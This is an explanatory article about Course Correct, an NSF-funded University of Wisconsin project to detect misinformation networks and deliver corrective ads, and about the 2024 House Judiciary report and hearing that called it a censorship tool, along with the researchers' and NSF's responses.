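# Course Correct: the University of Wisconsin misinformation project that a House report called a censorship tool

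## What Course Correct was and how it was meant to work

Course Correct was a research project to build an online dashboard for journalists. The dashboard was meant to help them find the networks of social media accounts in which a false claim was circulating and show accurate information to the people in those networks. The University of Wisconsin-Madison led the project, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded it from 2021 until April 2025, when the agency ended the grant. Fourteen months earlier, a Republican staff report in the House of Representatives had called the project a tool of censorship.

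The NSF is the federal agency that funds university research in most fields outside medicine. Much of that research has no immediate application, and in 2019 the agency launched the Convergence Accelerator to help turn findings into something people can use sooner. The program funds teams that bring together researchers from different disciplines, companies, public bodies and nonprofits. It sorts the teams into tracks, each devoted to one social problem. Track F, "Trust and Authenticity in Communication Systems", opened in 2021. The NSF argued in its call for proposals that misinformation endangered ordinary uses of electronic communication, such as looking for work or assessing a security threat.

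In Phase 1, each team received up to $750,000 and had nine months to turn an idea into a proof of concept. Phase 2 offered up to $5 million to each team that the NSF selected to continue. The NSF put $21 million into the 28 Phase 1 teams of 2021, which were split between Track F and a sister track on the ocean economy. Twelve of the teams were in Track F, and six of those reached Phase 2. If every Track F team received its full amount, the track's funding would total $39 million.

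### Money and people

In 2021, the Wisconsin team won $750,000 (award 2137724) for a project on how finding and answering false claims on a large scale could help professional fact-checkers and, through them, democracy and public health. Michael Wagner, a Wisconsin journalism professor, was the principal investigator. UW-Madison's *Researchers Win Grant to Combat Misinformation About COVID and the 2020 Election* lists four co-investigators: Sijia Yang of the same journalism school, Munmun De Choudhury and Srijan Kumar of Georgia Tech, and Porismita Borah of Washington State University. Dhavan Shah, who directs a communication research centre at Wisconsin, and William Sethares, an engineer there, also took part. Several of them already knew each other from a nearly $200,000 NSF project on social media and mental health during the pandemic.

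A second award (2230692), worth up to $5 million, followed in 2022. Its official title is "Course Correct: Precision Guidance Against Misinformation", according to the University of Minnesota's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Track F* record. Leticia Bode of Georgetown University and Emily Vraga of the University of Minnesota, who study how corrections work, joined the project, as did Katie Harbath, who runs the firm Anchor Change. The award was a cooperative agreement, under which the funding agency expects to stay substantially involved in the work, rather than an ordinary grant, which leaves the recipient largely alone.

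UW-Madison's *Team receives $5 million award to continue research on misinformation correction* names four partners outside the universities: the Capital Times, a Madison newspaper; the nonprofit newsroom Wisconsin Watch; the fact-checking site Snopes; and the International Fact-Checking Network, a worldwide association with 135 signatories at the time. Some of the federal money went to newsrooms. Wisconsin Watch (2022) expected about $166,000 over 18 months and planned to spend it on a reporter covering misinformation. Its director, Andy Hall, said the newsroom would stay independent, and its policy gives funders no control over editorial decisions. Phoebe Petrovic took the post in 2023. According to Wisconsin Watch (2023), the researchers also meant to study whether coverage by Petrovic and by reporters at the Capital Times and Snopes changed the flow of false information. The newsrooms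 were therefore both users of the tool and subjects of the research, and the grant paid for Petrovic's part of the coverage under study.

### From a false claim to a correction

The fullest public description of the method is the abstract of the 2021 award, which Pandemic PACT's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Track F* page reproduces. Wagner gave more detail in interviews. To illustrate the steps, suppose that posts begin to spread the claim that raw milk from a healthy cow cannot make anyone ill. The team had run pilot tests on raw milk, among other topics, as Wagner told The College Fix for *Feds give professors $5.7M to develop tool to combat ‘misinformation’*, but the posts, accounts and numbers that follow are invented.

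The software first has to find the posts, and a keyword search does this badly because the words "raw milk" appear in cheese recipes and public health warnings as well as in the claim itself. The team proposed to combine natural language processing, which analyses text, with computer vision, which analyses images, and a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things (raw milk, can carry, *Listeria*). The software then maps the accounts around the posts. The dashboard coloured creators of a false claim red, people who shared it yellow and people exposed to the shares green. It also gave journalists an "Impact Score", meant to help them choose what to fact-check. In the milk case, a reporter might see 40 red accounts, 2,000 yellow ones and 300,000 green ones, and decide to fact-check the claim. A claim with 200 green accounts is probably better left alone, since a news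 story would spread it to more people than the original posts had.

The abstract also describes a model that would predict who was likely to see misinformation next, based on attributes of users, features of messages and the shape of the network. The team would use it to identify what they called susceptible communities. An account that follows three of the heaviest sharers and often posts about natural foods would get a high score, even if its owner had never seen the milk claim. This part of the design intrudes most on people who have posted nothing false. It is unclear whether the team ever used the forecasts to target corrections. When Wagner described the method to PBS Wisconsin in *Michael Wagner on Federal Research Grant Cuts at UW-Madison* (2025), he left out the forecasting and spoke only of people who had already seen a falsehood.

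Wagner told PBS Wisconsin that, to establish that a claim was false, the team looked for at least three independent fact-checks or research studies that agreed. The claim that raw milk from healthy-looking animals is safe easily meets this standard, because food safety agencies and studies of outbreaks have repeatedly shown that such animals can pass on *Listeria*, *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. The dashboard could flag a new rumour within hours, which is what Yang had in mind when promising journalists "real-time signals to identify emerging misinformation", but the correction would have to wait until three independent fact-checks or studies were available. The rule makes corrections more reliable but slower. It also leaves open which fact-checkers count as independent and what happens when they disagree. The College Fix had earlier asked Wagner how the project defined "verifiably accurate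 information" and had no reply by the time it published.

The next step is writing the correction. Vraga and colleagues summarize their advice with the acronym REACT, which the University of Minnesota's *Course Correct* article spells out: repeat the true facts, show empathy, offer an alternative explanation, cite credible sources and be timely. The alternative explanation matters most for the wording. Vraga explains that people told only that a claim is false may remember the claim but forget that it was false, whereas a true account can replace the false one in memory. In the milk case, a good correction would therefore say that raw milk is not safe, and add that a healthy-looking cow can carry *Listeria* and that brief heating kills the bacteria.

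Accounts differ on who was to write the messages. UW-Madison's *Course Correct Working to Help the Public Understand Accurate Information* describes directing journalists' corrections into the networks, while Wagner in 2025 described the research team as creating the messages.

The team buys an ad through a platform's ordinary advertising system and shows it to people who saw the claim. Wagner told WXPR (2021), a public radio station in Wisconsin, that the aim was to reach those exposed to bad information, not to win over the people trying to sow chaos. The method leaves the false post untouched, whereas in content moderation a platform removes, labels or demotes it. The abstract and the university announcements do not explain how the team would turn a map of particular accounts into an audience that an advertising system accepts.

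Finally, the team tests the wording with an A/B test, which shows different versions of a message to comparable groups and compares the results. Facebook and Twitter already offered such tests to advertisers, and the 2021 plan was to use them. In the milk case, version A might open with a recent outbreak and version B with what pasteurisation does. Suppose a survey afterwards finds that 30% of a group that saw neither ad believe the claim, compared with 27% of those who saw A and 24% of those who saw B. The journalist would then run B. For the result to mean much, the platform must show the versions to similar people, which a system built to find the people most likely to click does not guarantee. Somebody must also measure belief, because a click on an ad does not show that the reader changed their mind.

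### What the team proposed and what it built

In the 2021 abstract, the team proposed laboratory tests of corrections, which people see after a false claim, and of inoculation messages, which warn them about the claim or supply the facts beforehand so that they resist it. Recommender techniques, like those that suggest films to viewers, would help the team choose the most effective messages. The team would then deliver these in field experiments through ad-buying, automated bots and online influencers.

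Advertising is the only one of those channels that appears in other accounts of the project. UW-Madison's announcement of the 2021 award mentions only ads on Facebook and Twitter, and Wagner spoke only of ads in 2021 and 2025. Washington State University's *Don’t read all about it* describes researchers testing corrections as ads shown to people who had already encountered the false information. The project seems never to have used bots or influencers, and it may not have used inoculation either. This matters for judging the project because an ad is labeled as paid content, while a bot can pass for an ordinary user. Someone who read only the abstract could reasonably have expected bots.

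The abstract describes doubt about the integrity of US elections and hesitancy about COVID-19 vaccines as two crises the project would help to address. Wagner told The College Fix that both were proof-of-concept examples and that the proposals had always allowed for a wide range of issues. The pilot topics he listed were raw milk, genetically modified foods, vaccine safety, fluoride in water, COVID-19 and sunscreen.

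By September 2022 the team reported that it had a detection system and "promising preliminary tests" of corrections inside the networks where false claims were spreading. It had also interviewed journalists, who wanted help spotting misinformation early and knowing how best to respond. The abstract of the second award, as quoted by The College Fix, centres on the "flexible and dynamic digital dashboard". In Phase 2, the team planned to complete a version of the detection system that could work at scale, train journalists on the dashboard, test its value in randomised controlled trials and then take it to the fact-checking network's signatories. When Washington State University later wrote about the project, the dashboard had been renamed Chime In and the researchers were still developing it, with a test due later that year. None of these accounts describes a reporter using it on a live story.

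### Observed correction

The idea behind the ads comes from research on what Vraga calls observed correction, in which bystanders see one person publicly correct another. The person who posted the falsehood has already taken a position and may defend it. Bystanders, who have not taken a position, are less likely to believe the false claim if they see it with a correction than if they see it alone. The correction can therefore succeed without persuading the poster, which fits Wagner's decision to leave the sowers of chaos alone.

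Other researchers have also found evidence for the effect. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword*, a paper on three pre-registered experiments in the UK, Germany and Italy, found that corrections from other users made people rate false news posts as less accurate and engage with them less. But when users wrongly flagged a true story as false, belief in that story fell as well. Readers apparently respond to the objection itself and cannot reliably tell whether it is right. Course Correct therefore depended heavily on accurate checking, because a mistaken correction shown to 300,000 people would do the same kind of damage the project was meant to repair.

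In *Correcting What's True*, Vraga and Bode (2025) ran an experiment that varied whether the person posting a story called it true, whether the replies did, and whether it was in fact true. They concluded that nobody should share misinformation to debunk it, because audiences take sharing for endorsement. This favours an ad that states only the facts over one that shows the false post with a warning.

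However, people read a reply in the same place as the claim it answers, within seconds of reading the claim. They may see an ad days after scrolling past the claim, or not remember the claim, and they know that somebody paid for the message. Experiments on replies make it plausible that such ads work, but the project needed its own tests to show it.

### What the tests found

Public results on the ads themselves are limited. Washington State University reports that people who saw the corrective messages were less likely than a control group to believe the false information and to repost it. Those are the right outcomes to measure, and a control group is the right comparison. However, the university's article does not give the sample size, the effect size or how long the change lasted, so readers cannot tell whether the effect was large or trivial.

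Two computer science papers from Kumar's group at Georgia Tech give fuller numbers. They cover English-language tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and do not test the dashboard. Both acknowledge funding from the two awards, other NSF grants, Microsoft, Google and Adobe.

*Reinforcement Learning-based Counter-Misinformation Response Generation* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2023) describes a language model called MisinfoCorrect that writes replies to false posts. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a program for better outputs and adjusts it to earn more rewards. They showed people a false post with two replies, without saying where either came from, and asked which countered the post better. Each comparison used 50 posts with two judges per post, and the researchers excluded cases where the judges disagreed.

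| MisinfoCorrect against | Cases where judges agreed | Preferred MisinfoCorrect | Equal | Preferred the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies by real users | 46 | 76% | 6.5% | about 17% |
| FC-GEN, a fact-checking generator | 44 | 61% | 18% | 20.5% |
| DialoGPT, a general dialogue model | 41 | 37% | 37% | 27% |

Real users were a low bar to beat, since two in three of their replies to misinformation are rude and abusive, according to the paper itself. Against DialoGPT, the percentages work out to 15 cases to 11, with 15 ties, which is too close to separate the two models. The judges rated the replies as pieces of writing, and nobody measured whether a reply changed a reader's belief. He and colleagues had in mind a web page where ordinary users could paste in a false post and get a suggested answer, but they left deployment to future work.

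*Characterizing and Predicting Social Correction on Twitter* (Ma, He, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2023), the other paper, is about predicting which false tweets other users will correct. The researchers collected 55,136 false tweets that had drawn at least one correcting reply and 17,787 that had drawn only other replies. They trained classifiers to distinguish the two groups using each tweet's wording, its engagement and its author's profile. A tool that could do this would let fact-checkers focus on the posts that nobody else is going to correct, and the researchers suggest that platforms could use it too.

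Their best classifier reached a precision of 0.80 (80% of the tweets it expected to draw a correction did) and a recall of 0.93 (it caught 93% of those that did). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.86. The authors call this high performance, but the group of tweets that drew a correction was much larger than the group that didn't. A rule that expected every tweet to draw a correction would have a precision of 0.76, a recall of 1 and the same F1 score of 0.86. If the authors scored their classifiers on the full groups, machine learning added little by that measure. It did better on a second task, telling the tweets with the highest proportion of correcting replies from those with the lowest. Those groups are nearly equal in size, and the best classifier had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with about 0.68 for a rule that put every tweet in the highest group.

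The newsroom trials were meant to show whether the whole process worked. Reporters would use the dashboard, corrections would go out, and researchers would compare the outcome with a control group. The team has published no results from these trials or from the planned study of Petrovic's coverage.

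## The House report's case against Course Correct

Criticism of the project began the month the NSF announced the first Track F grants. An early example is Katelynn Richardson's September 2021 article *NSF grants nearly $7.5 million to universities developing anti-'misinformation' tools* for Campus Reform, a conservative outlet that covers universities. Wagner answered her questions by email, defining misinformation as deceptive content that can do harm even though the people sharing it are unaware of this. The definition is loose because somebody has to judge both the deception and the harm, and Wagner gave no standard of proof like his later rule of three independent checks.

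An NSF spokesperson told Richardson that the agency "does not partner directly" with platforms and that each funded institution decides whether to do so. The Track F teams could therefore deal with the platforms very differently, so evidence about one team does not reliably show what another did.

In May 2023, Jim Jordan asked the NSF for documents about the grants. Jordan, an Ohio Republican, chaired the House Judiciary Committee. He also chaired its Weaponization Subcommittee (in full, the Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government), which was investigating whether federal officials had pushed social media companies to suppress lawful speech. He asked Wagner for documents in an August letter and sent a subpoena in September. Wagner shared the August letter with Inside Higher Ed (*Misinformation research plows ahead—but so do detractors*). Jordan had already said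 in that letter that the NSF program closely resembled attempts by other agencies to "use grants to outsource censorship to third parties".

Committee staff set out that theory at length in House Judiciary Committee's *The weaponization of the National Science Foundation* (2024), the House report. It is dated 5 February 2024, and the committee released it the next day, when the Weaponization Subcommittee also held a hearing on AI and censorship. Hours after the release, Jordan subpoenaed the NSF. According to Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024), Jordan complained that the agency "has not produced the highest priority documents". Committee staff had therefore published their findings without the documents their chairman most wanted. The NSF may have been to blame for that, but it is a reason to treat the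 findings as provisional, as the word "interim" in the subtitle suggests.

Democrats on the House Science Committee objected at once. In *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024), they described the House report as part of a year-long campaign to intimidate scientists and pointed out that their own committee has exclusive jurisdiction over the NSF. The complaint about jurisdiction has no bearing on whether the report's findings are right.

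### The argument about scale

Committee staff start from the premise that censorship was limited when people did the work, because one person can read only so many posts in a day. Jordan gave an example of the old method at the hearing (House Judiciary Committee, *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government*, 2024). In January 2021, a White House official emailed Twitter to ask it to remove a two-sentence tweet by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. about a death after a COVID-19 vaccination, and Twitter had to decide what to do about it.

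With AI, censorship is no longer limited by how much people can read, because software can read everything and flag whatever fits a description. Rep. Harriet Hageman of Wyoming told the hearing that Meedan, a technology organisation with another Track F grant, had pitched the NSF a system that monitored 750,000 blogs and media articles a day. At a minute each, more than 1,500 people would have to work eight hours to read that many. Rep. Thomas Massie of Kentucky feared "one bureaucrat who is censoring millions of people at once".

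The staff's last point is that the NSF was paying to develop such software. In their argument, it matters little that the agency would never run the software itself, because a platform could adopt a finished tool, and officials who had once argued over single posts could leave the work to a system that taxpayers had funded. The House Judiciary Committee's *Biden’s AI plan to censor you revealed* (2024), a news article that the committee reposted on its own site, says that what Twitter did to the story about Hunter Biden's laptop in 2020 "could soon be possible on an industrial scale".

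This argument concerns what a tool makes possible, so it does not need proof that anyone has used one to censor. It has some force against Course Correct. The expensive part of the project was detection, and software that finds 40 accounts spreading a claim about raw milk so that a journalist can answer them would find the same accounts for a moderator who wanted to remove them. Kumar's group at Georgia Tech had suggested that platforms might use its prediction model.

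For detection to lead to censorship, someone with the power to remove posts must receive the results and act on them. Wisconsin was building its dashboard for journalists, who cannot remove other people's tweets. The platforms can, but they already hold far more data about their users than an outside research team could collect, and would probably gain little from the dashboard.

### Promoting as well as restricting

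In the House report, committee staff call the projects "censorship and propaganda tools", a broader accusation than the one in the subtitle, which mentions only tools to "censor online speech". Jordan repeated the charge in an opening statement at the hearing, saying that government and technology companies could use the tools "to shape public opinion by restricting certain viewpoints and promoting others".

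The second half of that sentence matters for Course Correct because saying that the project removed nothing answers only the first half. The project planned to spend federal money on ads telling people that something they had read was wrong. Some of those ads could concern elections, in which the officials who control federal agencies have a stake. A person who thinks the government should stay out of such disputes can object to this even if every post stays online.

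The choice of subjects strengthens the objection. Doubts about elections and COVID-19 vaccines, the two examples in the 2021 abstract, were more common among Republicans by then. A team that checks claims fairly but looks mainly at subjects on which one party is more often mistaken will still direct most of its corrections to that party's voters. Richardson made a version of this point at the hearing, saying the topics in the grants seemed to target specific kinds of speech. But the pilot tests also covered less partisan topics, such as sunscreen.

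"Propaganda" is nonetheless a strong word for it, because the term suggests that the state decides on the message or that the message is misleading. In the published accounts of Course Correct, the NSF has no part in choosing which claims to check or wording the corrections, and committee staff do not quote a correction that turned out to be false.

### What the House report contains about Wisconsin

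Course Correct is one of the House report's four main examples, but the report contains little about it. The description of the tool is a short passage on page 21, where committee staff write that the project dealt with claims about elections and COVID-19 vaccines, outline its AI methods and put its funding at $5.75 million.

That figure is the sum of the two awards at their full value. Appendix A of the same document lists $2,370,316 for the Phase 2 award in June 2023. Adding the $750,000 from Phase 1 brings the total to $3,120,316, a little over half the headline figure. The gap probably arises because the NSF pays large awards in instalments. The larger number fairly describes what the NSF had agreed to provide, but it is wrong to say that Course Correct "spent over $5 million" by then.

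On page 27, committee staff reproduce an email that a project researcher sent to Twitter in 2023, after the company had refused a refund. This is the House report's only direct evidence of contact between the Wisconsin team and a platform. A refund implies an earlier payment, so the email shows that the team was a Twitter customer, as one would expect of researchers who planned to test messages as ads. An email listing posts for Twitter to take down would be much stronger evidence for the committee's case.

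The remaining material (between pages 29 and 36) consists of emails between Wagner and Michael Pozmantier, the NSF official in charge of Track F. The two discussed press coverage of the grants, including criticism by Jonathan Turley, a law professor and commentator. They evidently saw hostile coverage as a shared problem. Many people would want more distance between a researcher and a government funder, although some closeness is normal under a cooperative agreement. The emails concern the project's reputation and contain nothing about whose posts the software would find or what would happen to those posts.

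None of this material describes the Wisconsin team asking a platform to remove, label or demote a post.

### The charge of concealment

Committee staff also accuse the NSF of trying to hide what it was funding. Richardson, whose reporting had prompted some of the emails, summarised this accusation at the hearing. After the 2021 article, the NSF drew up a media strategy under which research teams were to stress the "pro-democracy" side of their work. After a second round of stories in early 2023, when Richardson was at the Daily Caller News Foundation, NSF staff discussed taking videos about the projects off YouTube.

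The draft strategy included a list of news outlets for researchers to avoid. Jordan told the hearing that the NSF had "considered blacklisting conservative media". The agency dropped the list only after a grantee at the University of Michigan objected, so "considered" is accurate. The list is still the most damaging thing in this part of the House report, because a federal agency that was spending millions on trust in communication had contemplated steering the researchers it funded away from part of the press.

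The missing press release is weaker evidence, because the NSF did not keep Course Correct secret. Committee staff note that the agency issued no release for the Phase 2 awards and treat the silence as deliberate. The NSF may have wanted less attention for the project, but UW-Madison announced the award and the abstract was public. Wagner had also confirmed to Campus Reform in 2021 that the team meant to test its messages on public platforms. Richardson told the hearing that the account of the grants' subjects rested on what the grants "state publicly".

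Richardson also asked why the NSF should fund "tools that tell reporters what is true and what is false" if it reacted to a journalist's fair questions by planning how to avoid attention. This is the most pointed criticism for a tool meant for newsrooms. The suspicion is understandable, but NSF officials devised the press strategy, while the accuracy of a correction would depend on the fact-checkers and journalists behind it. The emails are a good reason to distrust what the NSF said about its grants, but a much weaker reason to distrust what a Wisconsin newspaper might say about raw milk.

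### Evidence from the other three projects

The most quotable lines in the House report come from other universities. The University of Michigan team developing a tool called WiseDex told the NSF that its service would help platforms by "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". Rep. Kat Cammack of Florida read out more of the Michigan slides, in which the team promised platforms good publicity and no more need to defend their internal procedures.

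These lines are strong evidence against WiseDex, because its intended customers were the people at social media companies who decide what stays up. Paul Resnick, who led the Michigan project, told Campus Reform in 2021 that it would ask juries of ordinary people whether content was "misleading enough to deserve some enforcement action from platforms". Such action could include marking an article or limiting its distribution. WiseDex was therefore a tool for content moderation. Committee staff quote nothing comparable from the Wisconsin team, which planned to run ads and leave the posts themselves alone.

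The lines about gullible Americans come from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had a Phase 1 grant of $750,000. They wrote that veterans, military families, older adults and rural and indigenous communities were especially susceptible to misinformation campaigns, and they called reactive content moderation "too slow and ineffective". Course Correct's 2021 abstract also proposed to identify susceptible communities, and critics could fairly have pressed Wagner on that. But the Wisconsin model was to use people's online behaviour and connections, and the abstract did not single out veterans or the religious.

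Rep. Kelly Armstrong of North Dakota described a software company, apparently Meedan, with $5.75 million in grants that had told the NSF it would use its relationships with social media companies to counter misinformation. The censorship theory depends on a working relationship with platforms, and the only equivalent in Wisconsin's case is the dispute over a refund.

Several speakers conflated the four projects. Jordan said "disinformation researchers" had called their work censorship in slides for the NSF, although the slides quoted at the hearing were Michigan's. Rep. Gregory Steube of Florida named the University of Michigan, the University of Wisconsin and MIT, then said the grant recipients were building AI tools against "disfavored speech". The quotations that followed were all from Michigan and MIT.

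The day after the House report came out, Turley (2024) posted it with a warning about universities that join "a system targeting individuals and groups for censorship". The same post criticised the Global Disinformation Index, a group that rates news sites for advertisers and had put the libertarian magazine *Reason* among the ten riskiest. Course Correct did not produce those ratings, though the complaint about *Reason*'s rating may well be justified.

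### The hearing of 6 February 2024

The Weaponization Subcommittee heard four witnesses: Richardson; the journalist Lee Fang; Greg Lukianoff, who heads a free speech organisation; and Norman Eisen of the Brookings Institution, a former ambassador. Nobody from the NSF or the Wisconsin team testified.

Richardson was the only speaker to name Course Correct, listing it first among the examples and describing the dashboard mostly accurately. Armstrong quoted the grant text without naming the project, citing $5 million to find and correct "real world instances of dangerous misinformation".

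Rep. Darrell Issa of California proposed to Fang that the First Amendment should in effect bar the NSF from awarding any grant that abridges speech, and asked him to agree that Track F had paid for censorship. Fang was a sympathetic witness who had reported on the subject for years, but he would say only that "the potential is there" and that "if there is evidence" of the programs being used to censor Americans, then of course it would count. Issa replied that there clearly was such evidence and turned to Richardson, who said that the algorithms targeted particular kinds of speech. Neither of them gave an example of a Track F tool suppressing a post.

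The other side did not do much better. Eisen, who had read the House report only quickly, said that much of the evidence seemed to concern "legitimate sponsorship of scientific and technological research". Most of the Democrats used their time to talk about Donald Trump. Rep. John Garamendi of California came closest to defending the idea behind Course Correct, saying that a company facing false claims about its product would want research on how to respond.

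Massie said the answer was to "quit funding this", and he entered into the record a one-page bill that would prohibit federal grants for disinformation research and end NSF funding for Track F.

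## How the researchers and the NSF answered

Wagner's answer to the charge of censorship changed very little in two years. By March 2023, when The College Fix wrote about the project, the team had an FAQ sheet for people who asked about it. In it, the researchers said they did not moderate content and had no "ambitions to pursue" it later. Jordan first asked the NSF for documents two months later, so they had not devised this defence for the committee. In April 2025, a week after losing the grant, Wagner told PBS Wisconsin that pressing platforms to take down dangerous falsehoods was controversial and was "not what we do". The team wanted to leave the false posts online and also show people something true, "so that the truth can compete with the falsehood".

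Wagner replied to the House report in one sentence, writing that it was interesting to appear in a report about censorship "when our project censors exactly no one". The College Fix's *NSF paid universities to develop AI censorship tools for social media* printed this alongside the response of Paul Resnick, who referred the outlet to the website of Michigan's WiseDex. The site advertises content moderation, which Wagner could deny doing. It promises "more comprehensive, equitable, and consistent enforcement" of platforms' rules, and a video there explains how a platform could remove flagged posts or attach warnings to them.

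The denial is easier to assess next to a project that did report posts to platforms. In 2020 the Election Integrity Partnership, whose university members were at Stanford and the University of Washington, tracked false claims about voting and reported 4,832 web addresses to social media companies. The companies labelled, removed or put a warning in front of 35% of them, or about 1,700, although that figure may include posts that users deleted themselves. Times Higher Education's *‘Chilling effect’ as misinformation research comes under attack* (2023), an edited version of the Inside Higher Ed story, gives these numbers and quotes Wagner as saying that adding accurate information to a conversation is "not telling a social media company to throttle a post".

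Wagner was more specific about the September 2023 subpoena, which covered the university's communications with companies and the federal government about content moderation, on subjects that included mail-in ballots, allegations of voter fraud and jokes from the Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site. Wagner named Hunter Biden's laptop, critical race theory and the Great Barrington Declaration (a statement by three epidemiologists against lockdowns) and said: "We literally had no communications about any of those things." That is believable for those three subjects, but if it means communications of any kind, it cannot be true of the committee's whole list, because the team had told the NSF in 2021 that it would work on doubts about elections. The subpoena was about moderation, however, and committee staff quoted no request from Wisconsin to moderate anything in the report they published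 five months later. It is unclear how many documents the university had handed over by then.

Jordan wrote to Wagner that the investigation included "intermediaries who may or may not have had a full understanding" of what the government was doing, so a sincere denial would not have satisfied him. On this view, an honest researcher could be part of a censorship scheme without knowing it. That is possible, but then the researcher's intentions are irrelevant, and the committee would have to show what somebody did with the research, such as passing a list of accounts to a platform.

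### Journalists and other users

The FAQ sheet also addressed the fear that federally funded academics would tell reporters what to write. The team said journalists would "decide for themselves what topics they want to cover" and produce their stories independently of the researchers.

This answers the fear that the team would dictate coverage to journalists, but the team could still influence what they covered. In its February 2023 announcement, UW-Madison said the tool's evidence would help journalists "decide what issues to cover". Washington State University describes a "detection team" that looked for the top-trending falsehoods of the day. A reporter who opens the dashboard and finds a ranked list of claims already marked as false can ignore them all, but someone else has chosen what is on the list. Press offices and wire services influence newsrooms in a similar way every day, so this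 is hardly sinister. But the quality of the list still matters, however independent the reporter is.

The team also had users other than journalists in mind. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, raised this in October 2023 while disputing comments by the NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Demands Answers on Taxpayer-Funded Censorship*, Cruz described the dashboard as a tool "so public officials can identify" trending misinformation and correct it. That is an exaggeration, because the 2022 abstract, which Cruz quotes in the copy of his statement archived by Vote Smart, mentions public health organisations, election officials and commercial outlets only as users who "could ultimately" adopt a further developed version.

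Still, Cruz had found a gap in the defence. Wagner told Inside Higher Ed that the tool was for "journalists, and potentially others", including companies and governments. Few people would mind if an election office used it to correct a rumour about polling hours, but it would be more troubling if officials used it to map the accounts that criticised how they had run an election. The FAQ's assurances about journalists do not cover that use.

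### Elections, vaccines and raw milk

Critics also suspected the team of disguising what the project was about. The evidence for this begins with the 2021 abstract, which covered election doubts and hesitancy about COVID-19 vaccines. UW-Madison announced the award that October under a headline about COVID and the 2020 election. Days later, according to WXPR's *Fighting Misinformation* (2021), Wagner said the mission centred on those two subjects and complained that the country was debating whether Joe Biden had won instead of debating ideas.

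The February 2023 announcement seems to describe a different project. The university wrote of "a particular focus on food safety", gave raw milk and vaping as examples and said food safety problems cost the US economy $10 billion to $15 billion a year. It mentioned neither elections nor COVID-19. The House report quotes Wagner pointing the NSF to this announcement when critical coverage appeared, so he evidently thought it would help answer the critics. According to The College Fix, notes from the NSF's media strategy sessions include advice that researchers stress the "non-ideological" nature of their work, and the university wrote in the announcement that the team had often studied "non-partisan and non-ideological issues". The shared wording does nothing to ease suspicion, though a university press officer could easily have chosen the word without any advice from the NSF.

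The College Fix noticed the contrast and asked Wagner whether Course Correct had changed direction. "No," he replied, saying that elections and COVID-19 were proof-of-concept examples in a plan that had always been broader.

Earlier documents support him on the plan's breadth. The researchers wrote at the end of the 2021 abstract, which Pandemic PACT reproduces, that their approach could be applied "across a range of topics in politics and health". Georgia Tech's *NSF Grant Could Lead to Better Computational Tools for Human Fact Checkers*, a page from January 2022, describes public health and elections as the first two areas and says the results could later be used in others. In September 2022, Shah said the team could adapt its system to product recalls, children's vaccines and natural disasters. These statements all predate the critical stories of early 2023, so the team did not invent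 its wider ambitions in response to them.

The researchers also had a scientific reason to favor food safety. Wagner said in the February announcement that corrections are often much more effective on apolitical issues. Bode suggested that this may be because food safety crosses party lines and because most people know little about it, so their opinions are "less set in stone". This is a good reason to test corrections on raw milk. But if corrections work best where people have no strong views, they probably work less well on claims about stolen elections and vaccines, the problems that the researchers had originally told the NSF the project would help with.

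"Proof of concept" understates the importance of those two subjects, though, because the team called them "two democratic and public health crises" in the abstract. The researchers also never dropped politics. When UW-Madison announced the second award, Harbath called tools like this crucial for the 2022 midterms and the 2024 presidential election, and in December 2023 Wagner still hoped the tool would be useful in the 2024 campaign. The Washington Examiner was therefore wrong to report in February 2024 that the tool had moved from vaccines and the origin of COVID-19 to food safety.

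Washington State University probably gave the most accurate account, saying that the detection team began with COVID-19 vaccines and the 2020 election and that the work was "expanding" to subjects such as raw milk and the HPV vaccine. Wagner was right that the plan had not changed, but the university was now presenting it very differently, as the critics said. The full proposals could show how prominent milk and sunscreen were from the start. Wagner said the proposals include the team's pilot tests on these subjects, but the 2021 abstract does not mention them.

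Wagner later recommended a bolder approach than the food safety announcement had taken. UW-Madison's *5 takeaways from a conference on free speech in higher ed* reports that he urged universities to promote misinformation research more aggressively, "even when it highlights partisan asymmetries" and invites attack.

### "Verifiably accurate"

The College Fix also asked how the project defined misinformation, and whether it relied on particular experts or on the positions of official bodies. Wagner answered that the goal was to share "verifiably accurate information, not opinions or stances". The outlet then asked what "verifiably accurate" meant, but had not received a reply when it published its article.

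One missed deadline is weak evidence of evasion. But Wagner had been using the phrase since at least October 2021, and the defence relies heavily on it, because the claim that truth was competing with falsehood depends on somebody having told them apart correctly. The rule of three independent fact-checks or studies is a reasonable answer, but he would have done better to give it in 2023 than on television two years later.

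In December 2023 he told Inside Higher Ed that labelling networks of low-quality information accurately and in real time was "a difficult problem to solve", and that "we do not serve anyone well if we get it wrong". He said the team would not rush the tool out for the election. He also described it as a way to find networks of misinformation or unverified information. Unverified information is a much larger category than misinformation, because it includes claims that may turn out to be true. The three-source rule would stop the team from correcting such a claim too early, but the software would still have mapped the people who were sharing it.

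### The NSF's defence

The NSF defended the grants in a letter of 13 June 2023, about a month after Jordan requested documents. It said they were awarded through merit review, in which experts assess competing proposals. Wagner made the same argument on PBS Wisconsin, stressing that the team did not know who its reviewers were. This is good evidence that the NSF did not simply give money to political allies. However, the agency's two criteria are intellectual merit and broader impacts, roughly whether the research is good and whether society would benefit. A proposal can do well on both even if a critic thinks no government should pay for it.

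The agency also wrote that Congress had asked for this kind of research. A spokesperson repeated the point to the Washington Examiner on the day the House report came out, saying that the NSF "does not engage in censorship" and had followed "statute and guidance from Congress" in funding research on technologies behind things like deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, audio or video. That description fits Course Correct badly, because the Wisconsin team worked mostly on ordinary false claims, such as that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility, and planned to answer them as well as study them.

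The letter's most effective point was that the NSF had chosen the topic of Track F in 2020, during the first Trump administration. That makes it hard to argue that the Biden administration created the program to silence its opponents. But the agency picked the winning teams in 2021 and 2022, under Biden, so the timing does not rule out political motives in every later decision. It also does little to answer people who would object to the program whichever party had started it.

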